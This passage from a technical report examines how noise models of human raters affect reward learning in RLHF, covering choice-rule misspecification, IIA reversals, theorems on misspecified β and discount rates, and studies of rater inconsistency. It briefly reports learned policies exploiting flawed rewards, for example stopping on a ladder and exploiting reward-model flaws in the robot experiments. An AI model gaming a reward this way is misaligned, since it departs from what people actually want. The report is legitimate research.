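Another reply is that the noise model is a hypothesis about people, which researchers can test like any other. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that a reward model recovers a rater's implicit preferences if the rater follows the assumed choice rule. They describe the correct rule as "essentially an empirical question" and show that a wrong one can lead to badly tuned policies. This seems right, but a test of how errors depend on strength of preference needs a measure of strength that doesn't come from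 the errors, and the comparisons in a normal RLHF dataset don't include one.

### When the model reverses the reward

A wrong choice model can also change which behaviour a learner ranks higher. Van Roy describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people favour clips that make progress towards the key. The learner modelled their choices as depending only on the reward collected within each clip, so it treated being near the top of the ladder as rewarding in itself. The trained policy climbed the ladder and stopped there. Van Roy and a colleague, Henrik Marklund, have since proposed a model in which people also count the value they expect after a clip ends. Under that model, people could make the same choices even if the ladder mattered only as a way to the key.

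Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, study a different assumption, which applies when raters choose among more than two responses. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a probability of being chosen proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. The ratio between two responses' probabilities then doesn't depend on which other responses are offered, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

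Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet. If people choose between the answers "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. Adding "feline" shouldn't affect the dog lovers, so "dog" should keep its 50% while the other two get 25% each. But if a model with IIA splits the first pair evenly and treats "cat" and "feline" as equally good, it must predict a third for each of the three answers.

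When a learner fits such a model to real choices, the fitted reward can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. If raters see one response of each kind, the fitted reward is higher for the more popular kind by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If they see two near-identical responses of the more popular kind and one of the other, the first two are each chosen 30% of the time and the third 40%. The fitted reward is then higher for the less popular kind by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

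Xu and colleagues produced the same reversal with a real reward model. They asked one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. A simulated rater, also GPT-4, looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases regardless of how many GPT-4 answers there were. After training on 800 queries with one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When the 800 queries each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because three similar answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that go to the single short answer.

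Xu and colleagues also work out when this happens in a simple model with two kinds of people and two kinds of response. If raters choose between pairs, the kind of response that most people prefer always wins in the end. If they choose among four responses, and the starting model produces the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind wins only if more than 66% of people prefer it. This threshold approaches 75% as the starting model produces the popular kind more often. The failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already tends to produce what most people want.

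Standard RLHF largely avoids this problem by using pairs, but some products collect choices from longer lists, for example when a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies. Inclusive learning, an alternative to standard RLHF, fails even with pairs. It trains a language model to produce each response with a probability that reflects how often people choose it. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one kind of response, but there are 10 ways to express it and 100 ways to express the other. Inclusive learning should produce the popular kind 60% of the time but does so only 13% of the time, because each of the 100 variants gets its own share. Since long answers have many more wordings than short ones, Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour length, whatever raters think of it.

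## The case that an approximate noise model is enough

Some researchers regard exactly known error rates as a convenience for proofs, and expect a roughly correct noise model to lead to roughly correct returns. Some errors in the model do serious harm, as in the Oppenheimer experiment, where a wrong choice model made a learner favour the less popular kind of answer. But a wrong β usually does no serious harm, and some recent methods don't need a known link function.

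### A wrong β

A wrong β shared by every pair only rescales the inferred gaps, so the policies keep their order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a learner that uses a person's actions instead of comparisons. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, with better actions more likely in every situation. Their Theorem 57 shows that the learner ranks all policies correctly however far the person's real β is from the assumed one. The real β may depend on what the person wants, as long as it is the same for all their choices. A correct ranking is not guaranteed under any other departure from the model.

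A learner that only has to find the best policy can tolerate a much less accurate noise model. Theorem 56 allows any noise, logistic or not, under which the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often.

That result does not carry over to comparisons of trajectories, because a person who acts has already weighed the risks. The two people in the earlier example rank A, B and C the same way, but one is better off with B for certain and the other with a coin flip between A and C. A learner that watches them act only needs to see which option each person picks more often. Raters who compare finished outcomes never make that choice, so the learner has to infer it from the sizes of the gaps in value between A, B and C.

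A wrong β can also matter when developers penalise drift from the starting model, as they normally do. Under the usual penalty, training leads to a policy that produces response y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/k),

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the inferred reward and k is the weight of the penalty. Kallus points out that the scale of the reward then affects how far the policy moves. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, A is better by 1.386, k = 1, and the learner assumes β = 1. If that is correct, the trained model produces A 80% of the time. If the raters' β is really 2, the learner infers a gap of 2.77 and the model produces A 94% of the time. If it is 0.5, the figure is 67%.

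Developers can avoid this by fixing the amount of drift instead of the weight. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is 0.19 for the model that produces A 80% of the time. If developers fix it at that value and the inferred gap doubles, k has to double too, and the model still produces A 80% of the time. Kallus finds the right k with a simple search on a separate set of prompts.

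### Wrong assumptions about time and chance

Small errors elsewhere in the model can do far more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the learner is wrong about the person's discount rate by any amount, it can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5. They call reward functions at that distance nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated.

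The cause is potential shaping. Suppose a learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and gives the kitchen a potential of 1,000. The gain for entering the kitchen and the discounted loss for leaving are both 900, so they cancel and the learner can't rule the potential out. But if the person's real discount rate is 0.89, the discounted loss is only 890, and each visit yields a net reward of 10. A robot that acts on the learned reward with the real discount rate might then walk in and out of the kitchen repeatedly. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

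Errors about the environment's dynamics have the same effect. If a learner's model assigns equal probability to an action leading to X or Y, adding 1,000 to the reward for X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for Y doesn't change the action's expected value under that model. If X really happens 51% of the time, the same change raises the action's true expected value by 20.

These are worst cases, and a learner restricted to modest rewards might never arrive at a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest a restriction of this kind, though it must not exclude the true reward. The problem should also be smaller for chatbots, because a reward model that scores whole responses uses neither a discount rate nor a model of the dynamics.

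Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in what the person does. Someone who slightly prefers A might pick it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers B might pick A 49.9% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same but their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their reward functions is 1. The distance exaggerates the error here, because it ignores scale and counts the reversal of a trivial preference as a complete failure. However, a person with strong preferences and a very low β would behave the same way, and reversing that person's preferences would be a serious error.

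### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too study demonstrations, not comparisons. Their method estimates the reward parameters θ by choosing the values that make the observed actions most likely under a model of the person. They ask how far these estimates can be from the true values when the model is slightly wrong, measuring the model's error by KL divergence.

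Theorem 2 is a negative result for tasks in which actions can vary continuously, such as pressing a pedal harder or softer. For any model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Low actions earn more reward when θ is near 0, and high actions when θ is near 1. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But θ may be near 0 if the person has a quirk that makes actions in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times as likely as the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk produces only about 3 actions in 10,000, so the person's behaviour hardly differs from the model. The learner is badly wrong because the only action it saw was one of those rare ones.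 Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

Theorem 3 is the good news. It assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of the probability curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The average squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction at the true θ, averaged over the situations that the person encounters.

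The learner's estimate is the θ that minimises a penalty, the average of −ln(probability of the observed action). With unlimited data, the penalty at the true θ exceeds its minimum by at most D. Because of the curvature, it also exceeds the minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true θ and the estimate. The squared distance is therefore at most 2D/c.

The same argument applies to a single gap between two trajectories. If the learner assumes logistic noise with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 at 80% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Suppose A is better by 1.27, so the learner's model predicts that raters will pick it 78% of the time, but they pick it 80% of the time. The learner infers a gap of 1.39, an error of 0.12. If A is instead better by 6.21, the model predicts 99.8%. If the true share is 99.9%, the learner infers a gap of 6.91, an error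 of 0.69. Being wrong by a tenth of a percentage point here distorts the inferred gap more than being wrong by two points did in the first case. Learning therefore degrades gently without an exact noise model only when preferences are not too strong.

Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a nine-square grid, where moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

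Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics can cause, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the mistake. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, but the results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, which rules out harmless-looking additions such as the kitchen's potential. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since doubling every reward changes the parameters but not how policies rank. The bound can also be too loose to be a practical limit. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500.

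The experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism in tasks with one unknown number. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction on each move. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In a second task, based on the game Lunar Lander, the learner inferred the landing pad's position from flights by pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In both tasks, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small.

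In a more realistic test, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As they did, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, with no sudden jumps. The small error at the end was expected, because the final model was exactly the policy that produced the data. The steady improvement before that point is the useful finding, although the test covered only one path from a wrong model to the right one.

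### The right kind of error

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, where the assumed model was further from the truth, replacing the correct model of a biased person with the standard Boltzmann model harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the two rewards are similar in size.

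In many cases, the learner did better than with the Boltzmann model if it knew the type of bias, even with the wrong value for its strength. It still did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply. An approximate model can therefore be good enough, but it has to include the main way in which people go wrong.

### Learning from majority votes

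The algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* needs no link function because it never infers a return. It improves a policy through many small steps, each of which works as follows:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and the new policy to produce several pairs of batches of trajectories, with one batch from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask a rater which batch in each pair is better.
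4. If the new policy wins most of the votes, move the parameters in the direction of the random change. If it loses, move them in the opposite direction.

A correct vote shows whether the random change raised or lowered average return, whatever the size of the majority. Steps chosen this way follow the direction of steepest increase on average.

The link function can have almost any smooth shape, but it must be the same for every comparison, treat the two options symmetrically and always rise with the difference in return. The proof also relies on raters who judge a batch by its average return. Suppose one policy earns 10 in 30% of its trajectories and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 1. The first is better because it averages 3. But a reliable rater who sees one trajectory from each will prefer the second policy 70% of the time, and collecting more votes will make a majority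 for the wrong policy more likely. With batches of 100, the first policy's average is almost always higher.

Comparing batches is much like comparing lotteries, so the rater has to weigh rare large gains against frequent small ones. A learner with a known link function would do this by arithmetic, but *Sign-SZPO* concedes that people may not combine the returns of a large batch accurately.

In theory, the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, though not necessarily the best one. Halving the part of the error that comes from voting mistakes takes 16 times as many votes per step. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 32,000 for a billion-parameter model.

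The experiments used two simulated robots and simulated raters. Some raters followed the logistic curve, and others followed a linear one, where the choice probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. The other methods in the table all assumed the logistic curve. One of them, ZPG, also makes random changes to the policy, but it uses the curve to estimate how much better or worse the new policy is.

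| Average return of the final policy | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Knowing the right curve gave ZPG a small advantage on HalfCheetah and almost none on Hopper. With the wrong curve, its return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Standard RLHF, in the last row, did badly even with the right curve, mainly because the policy exploited flaws in the reward model.

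These tests used only one pair of single trajectories per step, which worked partly because the robots' environments involve little randomness. The linear curve is also an easy case. On its straight part, a policy's chance of winning depends directly on the difference in average return, so the problem of rare large gains doesn't arise.

### Learning the curve and the policy together

Kallus keeps the idea of a reward but treats the link function as unknown. The method, semiparametric preference optimisation, starts from the formula for a policy with a drift penalty, which can be rearranged as

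ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/k + a constant for each prompt.

For two responses to the same prompt, the constants cancel, so the left-hand sides differ by the reward gap divided by k. Every candidate policy therefore implies a gap for every pair of responses, up to a common scale. DPO uses the same fact and assumes that the logistic curve turns gaps into choice probabilities. Kallus assumes only that some rising curve does so, and that it is the same for every pair. The aim is to find the policy whose implied gaps best explain the raters' choices.

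Kallus develops three versions of the method. PSPO sorts all the pairs by their implied gap and fits the best rising curve to the answers, averaging neighbouring results that are out of order. It then adjusts the policy to fit the curve better, and repeats both steps. OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the answers for pairs with similar implied gaps. Kallus proves that the effect on the policy scales with the square of the error in this estimate, so small errors matter little. RSPO compares pairs with other pairs instead of estimating a curve, and looks for a policy under which the first response wins more often when its implied lead is larger.

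All three versions then use the fixed limit on drift to set the scale. They can learn the relative sizes of gaps for the same reason a learner can find an option halfway between two others without knowing the curve. The gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so if the comparisons are varied enough, the only way to change the gaps' sizes without changing their order is to multiply them all by a single number.

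The guarantees also require that the best policy within the drift limit be among the candidates and that the comparisons cover the responses the starting model produces.

Kallus tested the three versions on simulated choices, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. The true curve ranged from logistic to one with a long flat stretch in the middle. With the flattest curve, the simulated raters picked the better response only 56% of the time for a gap of 1 but 94% for a gap of 2. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As it flattened, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO, whose practical version still uses a logistic penalty. PSPO was less accurate overall, but the change barely affected it. OSPO did best throughout.

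A small test with Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model, gave similar results. Kallus used 5,000 prompts and treated another model's scores as the true rewards. The flatter curves again hurt DPO most, but this time RSPO was the most stable alternative, while OSPO and PSPO were noisier. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because there were only four runs. Neither test used human judgements, and the simulated raters always shared one curve, as the method requires.

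*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies a similar idea to ratings for sports teams and players. The method starts with the logistic curve and alternates between fitting the ratings and fitting the curve. It improved predictions and rankings on simulated data and on results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. The learned curve can have flat stretches, so the model may give two players with slightly different ratings exactly even odds when there is too little data to separate them. The method also assumes one symmetric curve for all matches.

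If each pair can have its own curve, and raters only have to split evenly between equally good responses, the choices generally reveal only the order of the responses, just as they do when β varies by pair. Kallus notes that developers can still train a policy that does well on some reward that ranks every pair as the raters do, but a different policy may be better by the raters' values.

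## Do people err as the model says?

Whether one curve with one β fits every pair depends partly on how people behave, which experimenters can test without knowing anyone's returns. The Boltzmann model makes three predictions. First, a rater who sees the same pair repeatedly answers independently each time, with the same probability of choosing each option. Second, log-odds, the ln(P/(1 − P)) in the inversion formula, add up along a chain, so the log-odds for A over C equal those for A over B plus those for B over C. Third, only the difference in return affects the error rate. People do make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal, as the model implies, but researchers have found exceptions to all three predictions.

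### Asking the same person again

Economists have studied repeated choices mostly with lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times. In one part, other questions separated the repetitions. In another, the same question came up three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance. Even then, 71% of them gave different answers, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. People who switched in one part tended to switch in the other. Nearly all the switching happened on "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better.

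Switching answers doesn't by itself contradict the model. A rater who picks A 80% of the time, asked the same question three times, will give a mix of answers 48% of the time. It is harder to explain why people change an answer moments after giving it, when they know the question is the same. Agranov and Ortoleva compared three explanations, tastes that vary from moment to moment, mistakes, and deliberate randomization, and favoured the last. In deliberate randomization, people want a mixture of the options, much as an investor splits money between two funds.

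If people vary their choices on purpose, the inversion formula wrongly treats that variation as error. Suppose someone hedges by picking A twice and B once in every three repetitions. With β = 1, a learner infers a gap of 0.69 from the 67% share, although the share reflects a taste for hedging. The person's answers also aren't independent. They are never identical across the three repetitions, whereas a Boltzmann-rational rater with the same share would give three identical answers a third of the time.

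Other experiments confirm that many people choose to randomize when they can. In *Ranges of Randomization*, participants could mark a range of values where they wanted chance to decide, and about three quarters did so in at least two of three questions. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people twenty copies of the same choice at once. A sizable fraction mixed their answers in every kind of task, even when one option offered a better chance of a good prize and no greater risk of a bad one. Most theories in which people like mixtures can't explain mixing in that case. Some of these people also responded to an intervention, so part of the mixing looks like a misunderstanding.

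Why people switch remains in dispute. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that ordinary random choice accounted for most of the mixing, while a taste for mixtures or incomplete preferences accounted for only a small share. Coricelli also argues that switching under both kinds of repetition leaves its nature unsettled. Deliberate hedging probably matters less in RLHF, where a rater usually sees a pair once and gains nothing by spreading answers.

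There is less evidence on people who rate AI outputs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two responses to their own past queries, one of which drew on their personal details. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later.

| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
| --- | --- |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
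| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The Boltzmann model predicts that stronger preferences are more repeatable, and here they were, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The model also gives the overall figure of 68% for a rater who picks one response of each pair 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 (ignoring any repeats where people switched to "about the same"). But raters who were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would match it too. Two answers per pair aren't enough to distinguish these cases, even though every gap is 1.386 in the first, while in the second most gaps are zero and the others have no upper limit.

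Judgements of similarity are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how alike two responses were. When they later saw a pair again in reverse order, nobody's rating changed by more than one point. People may therefore see much the same differences each time and still change their minds about which response they prefer.

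In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing datasets for near-repeats, which they note are rare in RLHF data. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

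Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical. They attributed 25 to people who had no real opinion and 14 to people who formed one on the spot. Those labels rest on the researchers' reading, and a person's scores can drift without changing which response they would choose. A rater with no opinion also does little harm in a comparison if they are equally likely to choose either response, since the learner correctly infers a gap of zero. Such a rater does harm when they pick whichever response is longer or comes first.

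The split can also drift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. Votes that both answers are bad became more common, and after accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the paper attributes the remaining rise to the voters. Higher standards change which pairs produce a winner, even if they don't change which answer in a pair is better.

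### Do log-odds add up?

Additive log-odds are the strictest of several conditions called stochastic transitivity. The table applies each condition to a rater who picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

| Condition | How often the rater must pick A over C |
| --- | --- |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | 85.7% |

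*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also defines a linear version, which allows any increasing link function. The linear version requires a share above 80% here, but the exact figure depends on the link function. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that researchers rarely check the linear version, and their new tests found substantial violations in real data.

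People can fail even the weak condition without being confused. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a mixture model in which a person draws a complete ranking at random on each occasion. If the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely, the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, although every answer follows a consistent ranking. A crowd divided equally among the three rankings would produce the same shares.

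A model can represent cycles if it gives each response more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each response as a vector. In the simplest case, each vector is a direction, and the log-odds for a pair are the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. The paper's model predicted cyclic test data almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Those data were selected for their cycles, so they don't show how common cycles are.

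Cycles seem to be slight in real votes. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties. Xing divided the log-odds into a part that some set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores could. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would produce a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so the exact Bradley–Terry model is probably false for these votes. But after a correction for sampling noise, the best set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit.

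In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to compare each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. For unrelated models the prediction held almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.99 where the theory requires 1. For related models the log-odds did not add up, and the direct results were more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. In the inversion formula with β = 1, these win rates correspond to gaps of 0.61 and 0.42.

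Bakshi and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier on the difference between two models' scores, which they set to 1 for pairs of unrelated models. In this report's notation, the multiplier is a β that varies with the kind of pair.

| Models compared | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
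| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

The order of the leaderboard hardly changes after a correction, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models.

All these votes are pooled across many people and prompts. As the earlier mixed-crowd example showed, pooled log-odds can fail to add up even when every voter is Boltzmann-rational. The Arena results are therefore evidence against fitting one set of scores to everybody, but much weaker evidence about whether any individual errs as the model predicts.

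### Errors that depend on more than value

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tell similar options apart more reliably than dissimilar ones, as Bakshi and colleagues note. If someone compares two recordings of the same piece of music, the better performance may win almost every time. If they compare either recording with a different piece, the choice is a matter of taste and the answers vary more. One explanation is that similar options share some of the random error in a person's judgement, and the shared part cancels when the person compares them. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the noise for two versions of one model.

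The same thing may happen in RLHF, where raters often compare two responses from one model. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on people's choices between summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for summaries by the same model. The effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone, so they consider the question unresolved.

Xing addresses the opposite case, where raters barely notice a large difference, for example because one response contains a subtle error that takes effort to find. A Bradley–Terry learner then underestimates the difference, as with the medical claim in the earlier example. In Xing's model, each pair has its own β, which rises with the attention the rater pays to what matters.

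Variable attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose, to fill in numbers, that β is 0.4 when raters compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C and 2 for B with C. Raters then pick A over each of the others 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

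The Arena votes don't settle how much attention matters. Xing found the largest excess of cycles on coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more effort, but says that this doesn't establish the cause. Bakshi and colleagues object that if limited attention were the main influence, votes between near-copies should be less decisive, but they found that these votes were more decisive. Voters did call ties more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Some voters may therefore miss the difference between near-copies, while those who notice it agree about which answer is better.

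Raters' beliefs about an AI system's abilities can also affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

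They suspected that people judge what the car might do next as well as what it did. Suppose the time saved by driving fast has a value of 1 and an accident has a value of −20. A rater who thinks fast driving leads to an accident 1% of the time values it 0.8 more than cautious driving, while one who thinks it does so 10% of the time values it 1 less. With β = 1, the first rater picks the fast video 69% of the time and the second 27%, although they want the same things and watched the same pair of videos.

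The experiment found a difference in that direction. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash leans more towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video.

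The study has two limitations. Dandekar and colleagues used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the introductory videos may have affected which answers participants were that confident in. A crash may also make people value safety more without changing what they expect of the car. Participants' written comments became more critical of the car's abilities after the crash, which supports the explanation that their beliefs changed but doesn't rule out that they came to value safety more.

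A rater who prefers caution isn't making a mistake if the car really is clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliff squares. When half of the agent's moves were random, training on the choices of a rater who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, a rater who knew that gave 7.9, and one who expected half the moves to be random gave 3.5. But when 10% of moves were random, a rater who assumed perfect control gave a higher return than one who knew the true figure.

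### Error, bias and difference of opinion

Developers usually check their data by measuring how often two raters agree. The agreement rate can't distinguish between random error, systematic bias and real differences of opinion. The table gives three possible reasons why raters might pick a long response A over a short response B 80% of the time.

| Reason for the 80% | Same person agrees on a repeat | Two people agree | A's share once both are equally long |
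| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error: A is better, and everyone picks it 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Bias: A and B are equally good, but everyone leans towards length | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Opinion: 80% of people always pick A, and 20% always pick B | 100% | 68% | 80% |

More answers would average out only the random error.

Actual agreement is often close to the table's 68%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with higher agreement on law than on the arts. If experts repeat their own answers no more reliably than the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, that inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement, without any difference of opinion. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this explanation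 can't be ruled out without having the experts judge the same pairs again.

The rubrics paper treats 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, as a practical upper bound on how well any model could predict the experts' choices. That bound is correct only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. With any other pattern of noise, the ceiling is higher. For example, if every pair splits about 83 to 17, two experts still agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular report matches a single expert's choice 83% of the time.

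Some apparent disagreement is about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred one answer, they agreed fairly well.

Carelessness explains only part of the rest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. In 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and often found more than one likely cause per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, while factual errors and similar faults in the responses were a factor in 14% and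 24%. Vague prompts also contributed. For example, a request to pretend to be a database server got a self-description in one response and a command prompt in the other.

Reward models trained on these data gave one response a clearly higher score even when raters were divided, much as they did when raters agreed. However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and didn't ask the raters again, so some of the disagreement they attributed to taste may be random error.

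Experts can disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts disagreed when rating AI responses about mental health, which the paper attributes to their different professional frameworks and norms. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines and preserving disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that unclear tasks and ambiguous text can cause disagreement. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

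Systematic bias appears when a change that shouldn't matter affects people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Paired ratings of prompts that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

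Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise around a common value. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. Strict raters, who score nearly everything close to 100, have little room to be inconsistent, so they would look more consistent even if everyone's judgement were equally noisy.

### Data that would settle the matter

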